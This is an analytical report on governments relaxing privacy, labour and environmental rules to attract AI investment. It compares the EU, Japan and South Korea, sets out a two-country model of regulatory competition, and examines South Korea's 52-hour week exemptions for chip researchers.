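# When governments relax existing protective rules to attract AI investment

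## What it means to relax a protective rule, and how a gain would be measured

On 10 July 2026, Japan's parliament revised the country's personal information law to let firms collect and share personal data without consent for statistical analysis or AI development. The data can include medical histories and criminal records. The revision was meant to make Japan more competitive globally in AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

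The law that Japan loosened is a protective rule, meaning a law or regulation that restricts firms in order to protect people, such as data subjects (the people whom the data describe), workers, residents near a plant, or road users. A relaxation is any change that weakens the requirements of an existing protective rule. Regulatory competition means that governments set their rules to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. Relaxation and competition often occur together, but a government may also loosen a rule because its burdens have turned out to outweigh its benefits, even if no other government is competing for the same firms.

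"Relaxation" is a neutral term here and does not mean that a change is good or bad. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) distinguishes competition that makes rules looser from competition that leaves people worse off. The same competition can do both, and much of the argument over AI investment is about whether it does.

### The forms a relaxation takes

Repeal is the simplest and most visible way to relax a rule. An exemption leaves the rule standing but lifts it for certain firms or purposes, as in Japan. A special zone applies lighter law within a geographic boundary. Under a delay, the legislature keeps the duty but postpones the date by which firms must comply. Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, as when US federal law displaces state law. It counts as a relaxation only where the displaced law was stricter.

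Weaker enforcement is the hardest form to detect because the text of the rule stays the same. The American Prospect (2001) described a case in Virginia, where hog waste had washed down the Pagan River towards Chesapeake Bay. The federal Environmental Protection Agency sued Smithfield Foods, the largest pork producer on the US East Coast, and accused the state's governor of lax enforcement of national water pollution law. A comparison of statutes would still have shown Virginia to be as strict as its neighbours.

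Governments also combine relaxations with new duties. Japan's revision added financial penalties for serious misuse of data. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would put each exempt data-sharing deal on a public web page naming both parties. A relaxation should be judged by the net change for the people the rule covers, and reasonable observers can disagree about that change.

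### Subsidies, tax breaks and rules never made

Relaxing a protective rule is one of several incentives a government can offer an investor. In *The Role of Incentives in Investment Promotion*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, sorts incentives into tax, financial (such as grants and loans), in-kind (such as cheap land) and regulatory. In a 2024 survey of investment-promotion agencies in 35 member countries, 97% reported tax incentives, 86% financial, 49% regulatory and 31% in-kind. The regulatory figure overstates how many countries relax protective rules because it also includes simpler paperwork and dedicated help for investors.

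Tax exemptions and relaxed protective rules burden different people. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment, generally on condition that they create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Fredericksburg Free Press reported that the exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Taxpayers bear that cost, and auditors can add it up. When a government relaxes a protective rule, the burden falls on the people the rule protected, and no budget records it, so the change looks cheap, particularly to a finance ministry.

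The OECD's *Checklist for Foreign Direct Investment Incentive Policies* (2003) stated that, in the view of its member countries, governments should not attract investors by weakening core labour standards or the rules that protect health, safety and the environment. It also called the evidence on regulatory incentives sparse and anecdotal. Part of this gap in evidence comes from the checklist's definition of an incentive, which covered only inducements closed to comparable domestic firms and so left out exemptions open to everyone, like Japan's.

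A country that has never had a rule on a practice does not relax one by choosing not to regulate, even if that choice attracts firms. Laws that a parliament has passed but whose duties have not yet begun are a less clear case. This report treats them as existing rules, so postponing them counts as a relaxation, but dropping a bill before it passes does not.

### What AI investment covers, and how easily it moves

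"AI investment" includes at least four things: data centres, chip plants, research laboratories and start-up funding. They vary widely in how easily they could go elsewhere, and relaxing a rule can attract only investment that can move.

Start-up funding moves most easily, since an investor can back a company in another country within weeks and a young company can often reincorporate abroad. Laboratories are harder to move because they depend on researchers, who have families and visas, though a firm can open its next laboratory in a different city. Governments can compete for a chip plant while the company is still choosing a site, but the plant is close to immovable once built. The same is true of data centres, though their choice of site is more limited. They need a great deal of electricity, and the state study that Fredericksburg Free Press summarised found that large, flat tracts of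 land and closeness to customers are also important, which puts Virginia's mountainous south-west at a disadvantage whatever its rules.

An investment's purpose matters as well as its physical form. Companies looking for the cheapest base from which to supply the world market respond more to tax incentives than companies that come for local customers or resources, according to the OECD review of the literature. A chip plant fits the first group better than a data centre that must respond quickly to nearby users. The OECD checklist adds that governments bid hardest against each other for large projects whose investors have little preference between locations, which are typically neighbours with similar resources. It found that bidding was most intense in cars, petrochemicals, electronics and information technology.

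Some rules apply to any product sold in a country, wherever it is made. A carmaker must meet a country's vehicle-safety rules to sell cars there, even if it builds them abroad. Relaxing such a rule may change what firms offer local customers, but it gives them less reason to relocate than relaxing a rule on local operations would.

### A model with two countries

Three quantities determine whether relaxing a protective rule is worthwhile. The value of protection, p, is what the people covered by the rule lose when a government relaxes it, measured in the same units as the gain from investment. Diverted investment, s, is investment that the relaxation draws from another jurisdiction. New investment, g, is investment that would not have happened anywhere without the relaxation.

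Suppose two identical countries each start with 50 units of well-being and have the same protective rule, which adds p. While both keep the rule, each has 50 + p. If one relaxes it alone, that country loses p but gains s, which is diverted from the other country, and g, which is not. The other country keeps p but loses s. If both relax the rule, the s each gains offsets the s it loses, leaving each with 50 + g. The right-hand column shows the results for p = 15, s = 12 and g = 5.

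| Situation | Each country's result | With p = 15, s = 12, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 50 + p | 65 each |
| One relaxes alone | Relaxing country: 50 + s + g | 67 |
| | Other country: 50 − s + p | 53 |
| Both relax | 50 + g | 55 each |

If the neighbour keeps its rule, a government gets 67 by relaxing its own and 65 by keeping it. If the neighbour relaxes, the government gets 55 by relaxing and 53 by keeping its rule. Relaxing is better by 2 in either case, so both governments relax and get 55 each, when they could have had 65 each by keeping their rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A local politician quoted in the OECD checklist said of investment incentives that "you can't say no, but you can't afford to say yes".

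In general, relaxing pays against a neighbour that keeps its rule if 50 + s + g is greater than 50 + p, that is, if s + g exceeds p. Against a neighbour that has relaxed, it pays if 50 + g is greater than 50 − s + p, which is the same condition. For the two countries together, relaxing pays only if 50 + g is greater than 50 + p, that is, if g exceeds p. Diverted investment drops out because it moves from one country to the other and adds nothing to the total. In the example, the combined total falls from 130 to 120 when one country relaxes and to 110 when both do, a loss of p − g = 10 each time.

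The trap therefore exists only when p lies between g and s + g, here between 5 and 17. If p is 4, both countries still relax the rule, but each ends with 55 instead of 54, so both are better off without it. If p is 20, neither relaxes, because relaxing alone would bring 67, less than the 70 each already has. Katharina Holzinger, working on competition over environmental standards, made the broader point that such situations are not all prisoner's dilemmas and that different structures call for different institutional responses. A treaty binding both countries to keep their rules would help them at p = 15, harm them at p = 4 and be unnecessary at p = 20.

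Three rival views of AI-related relaxations amount to different guesses about these sizes. The first is that relaxing rules brings worthwhile investment, so g is larger than p. The second is that governments risk a race to the bottom, in which regulatory competition leaves each with weaker rules than it would choose if the others held firm. On this view, s is large, g is small and p is in between. The third is that electricity, skilled people, capital and customers decide where AI investment goes. Then s and g are both close to zero, and a government that relaxes a valuable rule gives up protection for almost no gain.

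The model omits many features of real countries, which differ in size, play the game repeatedly and can relax a rule by degrees. Its most demanding assumption is that s, g and p can all be measured in the same unit. Privacy, unlike investment, doesn't come with a dollar figure, so p tends to be described in words rather than given a number. The dollar figure for investment is also misleading, because s and g stand for what residents gain from a project, not what the investor spends. According to Fredericksburg Free Press, a data centre site in Virginia can employ up to 1,500 people during construction, but most facilities need fewer than 50 for daily operations. Much of the rest of the money goes on chips and equipment made elsewhere.

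### Why announced investment is poor evidence

Governments that relax a rule usually defend the decision by pointing to the projects that companies announced afterwards, but some of those projects might have happened anyway. The OECD checklist uses the term deadweight loss for incentives paid to projects that would have gone ahead without them. It adds that in a fairly large share of cases the investor already firmly prefers a location before talks on incentives start, so the negotiation is about how to divide the gains. The OECD review cites research on developing countries in which between 58% and 98% of firms that received tax incentives, depending on the country, would have invested regardless. Those figures concern taxes and should not be applied directly to privacy or labour rules, but the difficulty is the same. The review also notes that incentives often serve as a tiebreaker between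 shortlisted locations. The winning location does get the project, but in the model it counts as s, not g.

Many announced projects are also never built, or are built years late. The UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), whose figures politicians often quote, describes its data on greenfield projects (new facilities built by foreign investors) as records of intentions, based on estimates of future spending rather than actual flows of money (*World Investment Report 2026*, 2026). A single project can dominate such data. In UNCTAD's January figures, reported in Real Asset Insight's *UNCTAD* (2026), France led the world with $69 billion of data-centre investment, but $43 billion of that was for one campus planned by the Emirati investor MGX. The value of announced chip projects grew by 35% in 2025 according to the January figures, but by 11% according to the annual report.

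Analysts disagree about how much of the pipeline is real. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 large data centres due to open in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, and expected 30% to 50% to be late or never built. Latitude Media (2026) added that only 5 gigawatts were under construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) rejects the gloomier headlines that followed. It was published by SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites by satellite and local filings. Over six months, the firm's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1%. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a stake in the argument. But its explanation makes announcements look less reliable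 as evidence, because it says the projects that vanish are mostly speculative ones that never had financing, equipment or a grid connection.

Texas shows how large speculative requests for grid connections can grow. Data-centre developers had requested 474 gigawatts of connections there by September 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, reported that no one knew how many were real. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

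Serious projects also fail, often for reasons that relaxing national rules does not address. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 US data centres in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 represented an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, and local governments stopped eleven of them through formal denials or zoning bans. For the first quarter, Fortune (2026) cited a count of at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion, though that count includes delays. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the group behind Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, has halted planned sites in the UK and Norway. It also cites a database in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction. That share would be high even if every project were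 sound, because a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

The long lead time also makes it unreliable to count the data centres that open after a relaxation. Many of those that open in the first few years will be on land that developers bought before the rule changed. Suppose companies announce projects worth 100 after a government relaxes a rule, and 60 get built. If three-quarters of those would have come anyway, 15 remain, and if 10 of the 15 would otherwise have gone to a neighbour, the relaxation produced 5 of new investment. Announcements don't include these deductions. To estimate them, researchers need a comparison with somewhere similar that kept its rule, which is the basis of the difference-in-differences method.

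## Privacy rules relaxed for AI training in the EU, Japan and South Korea

Researchers cannot yet measure how the 2026 privacy relaxations affect AI investment, because none had taken effect by early December. Japan and South Korea have passed theirs with later start dates, and the EU is still negotiating. The texts show what each government would let firms do with personal data, and on what conditions.

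In the EU, Japan and South Korea, privacy laws generally limit firms to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, and training an AI model is usually a new purpose. Asking millions of people for consent takes a long time, and some will refuse. The EU's draft would give firms a general legal ground for training without consent. Japan has written a defined exception into its law, while South Korea will let its regulator approve projects one at a time.

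### The EU: a general legal ground

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires a firm to have a legal ground for anything it does with personal data. One ground is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a firm process data without consent if the interest is lawful, requires the data, and outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Firms may process sensitive data, such as health records, only under narrow exceptions. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest for training, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but the legal position has been disputed.

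In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to settle the matter in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part, which postpones duties under the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The data part would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the Data Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission's stated aim was to improve competitiveness while keeping the same standard of protection.

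The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained that the Commission's new Article 88c would let firms treat developing and operating AI systems as a legitimate interest, except where other laws require consent. A separate exception would allow some sensitive data in AI training. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about someone would not count as personal for a firm that could not identify them.

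National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted at first. Their first compromise text deleted the new definition of personal data, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. A second text, dated 15 April 2026, explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

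Accounts of the next step conflict. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said that a text of 21 May deleted the legitimate-interest article. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that the same text added language suggesting that AI developers may rely on that ground. Both could be right if the governments had moved the idea from a binding article to a recital, part of the explanatory preamble to an EU law.

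By September the article was back, renumbered as Article 88bis, in a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council's negotiations. *KI* (2026), by Max Schrems's Austrian privacy group noyb, described the draft and pointed out that almost all the large US and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. That gives Ireland a motive to please them, but it doesn't explain why so many other governments agreed.

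The governments adopted their negotiating position on 21 October. Article 88bis would let firms process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Firms would still have to balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use, Cornelißen explains, because legitimate interest requires it, and people would keep their right to object. Training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A firm that finds such data would have to delete them or, where this is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

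The October position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed the Commission's version. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A new article restores part of the idea for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people described. If that recipient passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again.

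noyb calls the result "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argued that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, even for data that people typed into social media decades ago and for people who were never customers of an AI company. It also dismissed the Council's safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to organise compliance already apply to all processing.

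noyb is right that those general safeguards repeat existing law. But "automatically" overstates the change, because Article 88bis relies on a legal ground that includes a balancing test. What matters is how regulators and courts would apply the test once the legislature had singled out AI. In its September statement noyb predicted that AI would win in almost every case, which is a forecast about judges and regulators. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper ground for AI, but warns that a dedicated article could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal.

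Sens and Sievers (2026), in *Digital Omnibus*, expected the Commission's version to change much less. They wrote that firms can already claim a legitimate interest in AI and would still have to assess each case. On their reading, the article would mainly reduce doubt about what the rules are or how regulators will enforce them, and people would lose little protection. If EDRi's fear is correct, people would lose a good deal more, and the wording alone cannot settle which reading is right.

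ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once a developer has trained a model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. People would therefore have to object before training begins, which they can do only if they know that a company holds their data and how it plans to use them.

One objection, from noyb, is that the change is likely to favour large US companies, because most European firms have less data and capital. Latvia objected, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), that an exception only for AI breaks with the GDPR's practice of treating all technologies alike. For example, the exception would not cover a hospital that analysed records with ordinary statistical software.

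Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's government wanted an impact assessment first and thought websites should be free to repeat a cookie request after three months instead of four, so its vote was not for stricter privacy. noyb said in September that Germany had also sought to restrict people's right to have AI companies correct false data about them.

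#### Automated decisions

The Commission also proposed letting firms make more decisions by software alone. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions where they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract. Under the Commission's change, a firm could use this exception even if an employee could have made the decision. A phone company, for example, could let software decide whether to accept a new customer.

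noyb (2026) recommended improving this change, whereas it wanted lawmakers to reject the sensitive-data exception outright. The Council's first draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Automated decisions came up again in a recital in May, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported. White's summary of the October position does not mention them, and neither does The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Firms should not yet count on the wider exception.

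#### What Parliament still has to decide

The Council and the Commission cannot start final negotiations until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. National leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Parliament's committees on industry and civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Members have submitted more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS campaign site.

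Parliament may well demand changes. Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reported that almost all its political groups criticised the plans in early 2026. A study for its consumer protection committee found that the Commission's changes tended to weaken data protection, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

Criticism has continued since the October vote. On 17 November, Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The Council's position would make it easier for companies to refuse requests that are unfounded or excessive.

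### Japan: an exception for statistics and AI

Firms in Japan can already collect and use personal information without consent in general, if they specify the purpose and notify people, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). They need consent to acquire sensitive information, pass personal data to another company, send data abroad or change the purpose. Japan has no equivalent of legitimate interest for sharing data with third parties, so a developer that wanted another company's customer data usually needed those customers' consent.

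The amendment that parliament passed on 10 July 2026 removes this requirement for "statistical creation", which means producing statistical or analytical results from large datasets and includes using data to train AI. The exception applies only where the risk to individuals is low and the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has specified the activity in its rules. Firms must publish details of what they share. Recipients may use the data only within the published scope and may not pass them on.

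Treating AI training as a kind of statistics makes sense if a model learns patterns across many people rather than facts about any one of them. Much training works that way, but large models can also memorise passages and repeat them. How much protection people lose will therefore depend on whether the regulator's rules require developers to test for memorisation.

The government wanted to make Japan more competitive in AI, but four opposition parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, voted against the bill because they thought it could still disadvantage the public, according to *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* by the news agency Jiji Press (2026). Some in the opposition had unsuccessfully asked the government to exclude sensitive data such as medical histories. Japan has gone further than the EU's governments propose to go, since they would tolerate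 sensitive data in training material only if it remains there by accident.

The same amendment lets the regulator impose financial penalties directly for the first time. Until now a company risked criminal penalties only if it continued a breach after the regulator ordered it to stop. The new penalty, a surcharge, equals the money or other benefit a company received for misusing data. It applies only to certain violations, and only if the company failed to take reasonable care, the harm was significant and more than 1,000 people were affected. Businesses had argued that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data, while opposition parties called the surcharge too weak.

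The opposition has a point about deterrence. A penalty equal to the gain makes misuse unprofitable only if the regulator catches every case. Suppose companies earn ¥100 million from each unlawful sale of data and the regulator catches one sale in four. The surcharge then averages ¥25 million per sale, which leaves ¥75 million of profit before any criminal fine or loss of reputation. A company that misuses data internally, without receiving payment, might owe no surcharge.

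Other parts of the amendment are stricter than the old law. Where the law requires consent for a child under 16, a firm must in principle get it from the child's legal representative. Firms must give advance notice before collecting biometric data that people might not notice them taking, such as facial features, and people can ask a firm to stop using this data even if it has broken no rule.

The heavier criminal penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The consent exception, the surcharge and the rules on children and biometrics will follow on a date the government has yet to set, no later than 17 July 2028.

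### South Korea: approval case by case

Under South Korea's existing law, a firm that has lawfully collected personal information needs separate consent or another legal basis to use it for a new purpose. AI developers have had to work with pseudonymised or anonymised data, which does not suit every model. The government had already made temporary exceptions through a regulatory sandbox, which lets selected firms test products outside some of the normal rules. Developers of self-driving robots and telephone-fraud detection systems used it to work with original video and voice data, but approvals lasted only two to four years, according to *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) by the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC).

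The amendment of 20 August 2026 gives such projects a permanent route. A firm may use original personal data for AI development without new consent if the PIPC approves. The PIPC's chair, Song Kyung Hee, defended the change by saying that AI development is important for national competitiveness. The regulator also argued that exemptions scattered across laws to promote particular industries had not protected privacy well enough, and that a single set of conditions in the general privacy law would be better.

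It is not entirely clear how strict those conditions are. Before the vote, Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, listed four: anonymised or pseudonymised data must not suffice, the firm must have safeguards in place, the project must serve the public or protect people, and the risk of unfair harm must be markedly low. Under the English version of the PIPC's press release, an unofficial translation, a project need only meet either of two conditions: it would be difficult to do with pseudonymised or anonymised data, or it needs personal data for AI development in the public interest. Taken literally, that would open the route to purely commercial projects, which Min's list would exclude. The detailed rules, which the PIPC is still preparing, should clarify the matter.

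Firms that use sensitive data or unique identifiers must assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They must also disclose this use in their privacy policies. The PIPC must publish information on how the scheme is working. Projects that are technically the same as or similar to earlier ones will get a faster review.

Min mainly objects that the amendment moves the decision from accountable firms to the regulator without specifying who supervises the regulator. A regulator that is responsible for protecting privacy but also wants to help the national AI industry could become more lenient over time without any change in the law. The PIPC's published record of approvals would help outsiders notice such a shift, particularly if it includes the reasons for each decision.

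South Korea had strengthened its penalties earlier in the year. An amendment of 12 February 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10% of a firm's revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026). The GDPR's maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover. The Korean ceiling applies in three situations:

- A firm commits another violation within three years of an earlier penalty, deliberately or through gross negligence.
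- A deliberate or grossly negligent violation affects at least 10 million people.
- A data breach happens because the firm failed to obey a corrective order.

Large data breaches at telecoms, financial and platform companies prompted the February amendment, so it was not designed to compensate for the AI provisions. It may still protect the people whose data firms use for training. But a firm whose first offence affected a million people would not face the 10% maximum, however careless it had been, unless it had also ignored a corrective order. The amendment also requires firms to warn people of a possible breach before they have confirmed it. EU governments, by contrast, want to relax their rules on reporting breaches. Under the Council's position, firms would have to tell the regulator only about breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

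The August amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, which puts its start in late February 2027 at the earliest.

### One set of recordings under three laws

Suppose a phone company has recordings of two million customer-service calls. It told callers it was recording them to settle complaints. The recordings include names and account numbers, and some callers mention an illness to explain a late payment. The company now wants an outside developer to use the recordings to train a voice model that can answer routine calls.

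In the EU, under the Council's position, the company could rely on legitimate interest. It would have to work out why it needs real calls and why its interest outweighs the callers', tell them about the new use, and deal with objections. Mentions of illness are incidental in calls about phone bills, so the exception for sensitive data could cover them, although the company would have to delete any it found. A health insurer would find this argument much harder to make because its customers often call about illness. If the developer worked as the company's contractor, replacing callers' names with codes would not free it from the GDPR, since the Council's text keeps contractors subject to it.

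In Japan the company could give the developer the recordings, including those that mention illness, without asking callers, if the regulator's rules treat this kind of training as low-risk. The company would have to publish details of the arrangement, and the developer could not use the recordings to build a marketing list or sell them on. If the company sold the recordings outside these limits, the number of callers would easily exceed the threshold of 1,000, but the regulator could take back the price only if it established significant harm and a lack of reasonable care.

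South Korea's law would require the company to apply to the PIPC first. The company could reasonably argue that pseudonymised recordings would be unsuitable, because a voice can identify a person and disguising it removes the tone and accent that the model needs to learn. The mentions of illness would require a risk assessment. The public interest condition would be harder to meet. A model that detects telephone fraud would have a good chance of meeting it, since the sandbox already included such projects. A model that mainly saves the company money on call-centre staff would probably fail under Min's four conditions, though it might pass under the PIPC's shorter list.

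| | EU (Council position) | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the project | The company, with later checks by regulators and courts | The regulator, through general rules | The regulator, before training starts |
| Mentions of illness | Only if incidental; delete if found | Within the exception | Risk assessment |
| What callers get | A right to object | Published details of the sharing | A notice in the privacy policy |
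| Start | No date yet | By 17 July 2028 | Six months after promulgation |

### How the three designs compare

A general legal ground saves firms time and money because they do not need advance approval for a project. But regulators may discover a bad judgement only after training, when a person's data are hard to remove. Large companies can also afford lawyers to document the balancing test, while a start-up may be unsure whether it has passed.

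Japan's defined exception offers more certainty to a firm whose project clearly fits it. But the regulator has to predict which kinds of training are low-risk, and models change faster than rules. If the regulator defines the category too broadly, every firm in it can use the data before anyone notices the mistake.

Case-by-case approval lets the regulator stop a harmful project before it starts, so it keeps more of the protection. It also takes more time per project, and a developer cannot be sure of approval when it plans an investment. South Korea's faster review for similar projects should reduce the delay. As approvals accumulate, the system may come to work much like Japan's, with categories based on past decisions.

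None of these rule changes gives a foreign developer much reason to move. Japan's amended law also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan to sell them goods or services, according to A&O Shearman, and the GDPR has a similar reach. A US company can therefore use European or Japanese data under the looser terms while keeping its laboratory and data centres in the United States. Local developers may benefit more, especially if they have lacked data that only domestic companies hold, but they would still need computing power and capital to use that data.

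## Working-time, pollution and vehicle-safety rules relaxed for AI industries

Privacy laws apply to people's data wherever a firm keeps its computers, but rules on working hours, air pollution and road testing apply where the firm operates, so it can avoid them by moving. A government is therefore more likely to attract investment by relaxing these rules than by relaxing privacy laws, but only if the rule is what limits investment. If a project lacks electricity or customers, allowing longer working hours won't attract it.

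### South Korea's 52-hour week

South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours, 40 normal hours plus 12 of overtime. On 29 January 2026, its parliament passed a law to support the chip industry by providing power, water and roads and requiring fewer feasibility studies. Lawmakers disagreed about a clause exempting chip researchers from the 52-hour limit and removed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Semiconductor Act to Strengthen K-Semiconductor Competitiveness Passes Cabinet Meeting*. Yi's *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* (2026) notes that the ruling Democratic Party led the removal.

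The exemption soon returned in plans for a different law. In June the government announced industrial clusters outside the Seoul region, including AI data centres and an 800 trillion won ($594 billion) chip cluster in the south-west. By late July the industry ministry was drafting four labour exemptions for these zones, based on suggestions from business groups. Chip researchers could work more than 52 hours a week. Employers could keep temporary staff for four years instead of two before having to make them permanent, and could use agency workers in more jobs. They could also average working hours over six months instead of one, which allows longer weeks if shorter ones offset them.

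On 20 October the Democratic Party introduced a bill that included some of these exemptions. It would let managers and research staff in the top 3% of earners nationwide agree individually with their employer to exceed the limit (Lim, 2026, *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions*). The agreement could also set aside legal rules on breaks, days off, and night and holiday work (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). Temporary workers whose longer contracts ended without a permanent job would receive compensation. The party also introduced a version without the labour exemptions and set no deadline for choosing between the two.

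Working hours are a small part of the package. 권 reported in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"* (2026) that the zone law would contain about 320 exemptions, including ones that allow denser building and shorter environmental assessments. The government also wants to prepare chip sites within five years, down from more than ten. A company choosing where to build a factory probably cares more about saving five years than about having researchers work a few extra hours a week.

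Employers argue that companies are increasingly considering countries with more flexible rules. Lim pointed to Germany, where the cabinet approved a draft law easing some labour rules in mid-November. Six South Korean business federations called the exemptions essential to competitiveness and promised fair pay and health protection for the researchers affected (박, *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*, 2026).

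The Federation of Korean Trade Unions warned that exemptions for the zones "will inevitably become the norm". The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, said that four-year temporary contracts and long hours would not produce good jobs. Some ruling-party lawmakers agree with the unions, including Lee Yong-woo, who argued that the bill violates the principle that the law sets working conditions (한, 2026, *與 내부 '메가특구법' 비판 분출…"노동계 우려 확산"*).

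The contract clause may harm workers more than the clause on hours. A researcher in the top 3% of earners can often refuse a bad agreement or find another employer. A temporary factory worker has less bargaining power and would wait up to four years, instead of two, for a permanent job.

By 23 November four competing bills were stalled in parliament, Lim reported. Labour minister Kim Young-hoon had told the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions that the government would base its actions on agreement reached in talks between unions and employers, as 이 reported in *원포인트 사회적 대화 본격 논의 앞두고 김영훈 장관 “합의 토대로 추진”* (2026). Parliament had loosened the country's privacy law for AI in August.

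### How often chip firms use longer hours

Employers can already have staff work more than 52 hours a week if circumstances are exceptional, the employees consent and the labour ministry approves. Since March 2025 the ministry has let employers of chip researchers apply for six months at a time, rather than only the usual three. Under a six-month approval, the researchers may work up to 64 hours a week for the first three months and 60 for the next three.

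Few employers have taken up the longer option. Of the 62 applications for chip research that the ministry received in 18 months, only four were for six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026). Samsung Electronics filed 22 applications up to June 2026, two of them for six months. SK hynix, the country's other big chipmaker, filed five, all for shorter periods. In 2025, staff covered by approvals worked an average of 49.9 hours a week at Samsung and 46.3 at SK hynix.

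Both averages are below the ordinary limit of 52 hours. They cover teams whose employers had asked for more time, where long hours would be most likely. On this evidence, the limit does not constrain the typical week in chip research. Lee Yong-woo, who released the figures, opposes the exemption, but the data came from the ministry and the companies.

The limit could still restrict work for short periods that the averages don't show. An engineer who works 43 hours a week for eight weeks and 64 for the four weeks before a deadline averages 50. Without permission, the employer would have to stop work early in those last four weeks, perhaps delaying a new chip.

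The low number of applications is even harder to interpret. Employers have to justify each request and obtain employees' consent, so some may delay a project or hire more people rather than apply. Samsung received 25 approvals from 2023 to April 2025, or about 0.9 a month. It filed 22 applications in the 16 months from March 2025, or about 1.4 a month, while SK hynix went from no approvals to five applications. Approvals and applications are different measures, and the periods overlap slightly, but the increase suggests that employers request somewhat more extensions when the terms are easier.

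The figures also leave out companies that decided not to invest in South Korea. If the exemption drew research into the zones from Seoul, it would not increase total national investment. The government would still regard that as a success, because one of the plan's purposes is to move industry out of the capital region.

Indian states have also allowed longer working days, though as part of general industrial policy rather than specifically for AI. In July 2025, Telangana raised the daily limit for commercial establishments other than shops from eight hours to ten but kept the weekly limit at 48, according to *Telangana extends daily working hours for commercial establishments* (Das and Varughese, 2025).

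### How a US air permit works

Data centres cause local air pollution mainly when they generate their own electricity. Some use gas turbines because the grid can't supply enough power soon enough, and most keep diesel engines for power cuts. Both emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs.

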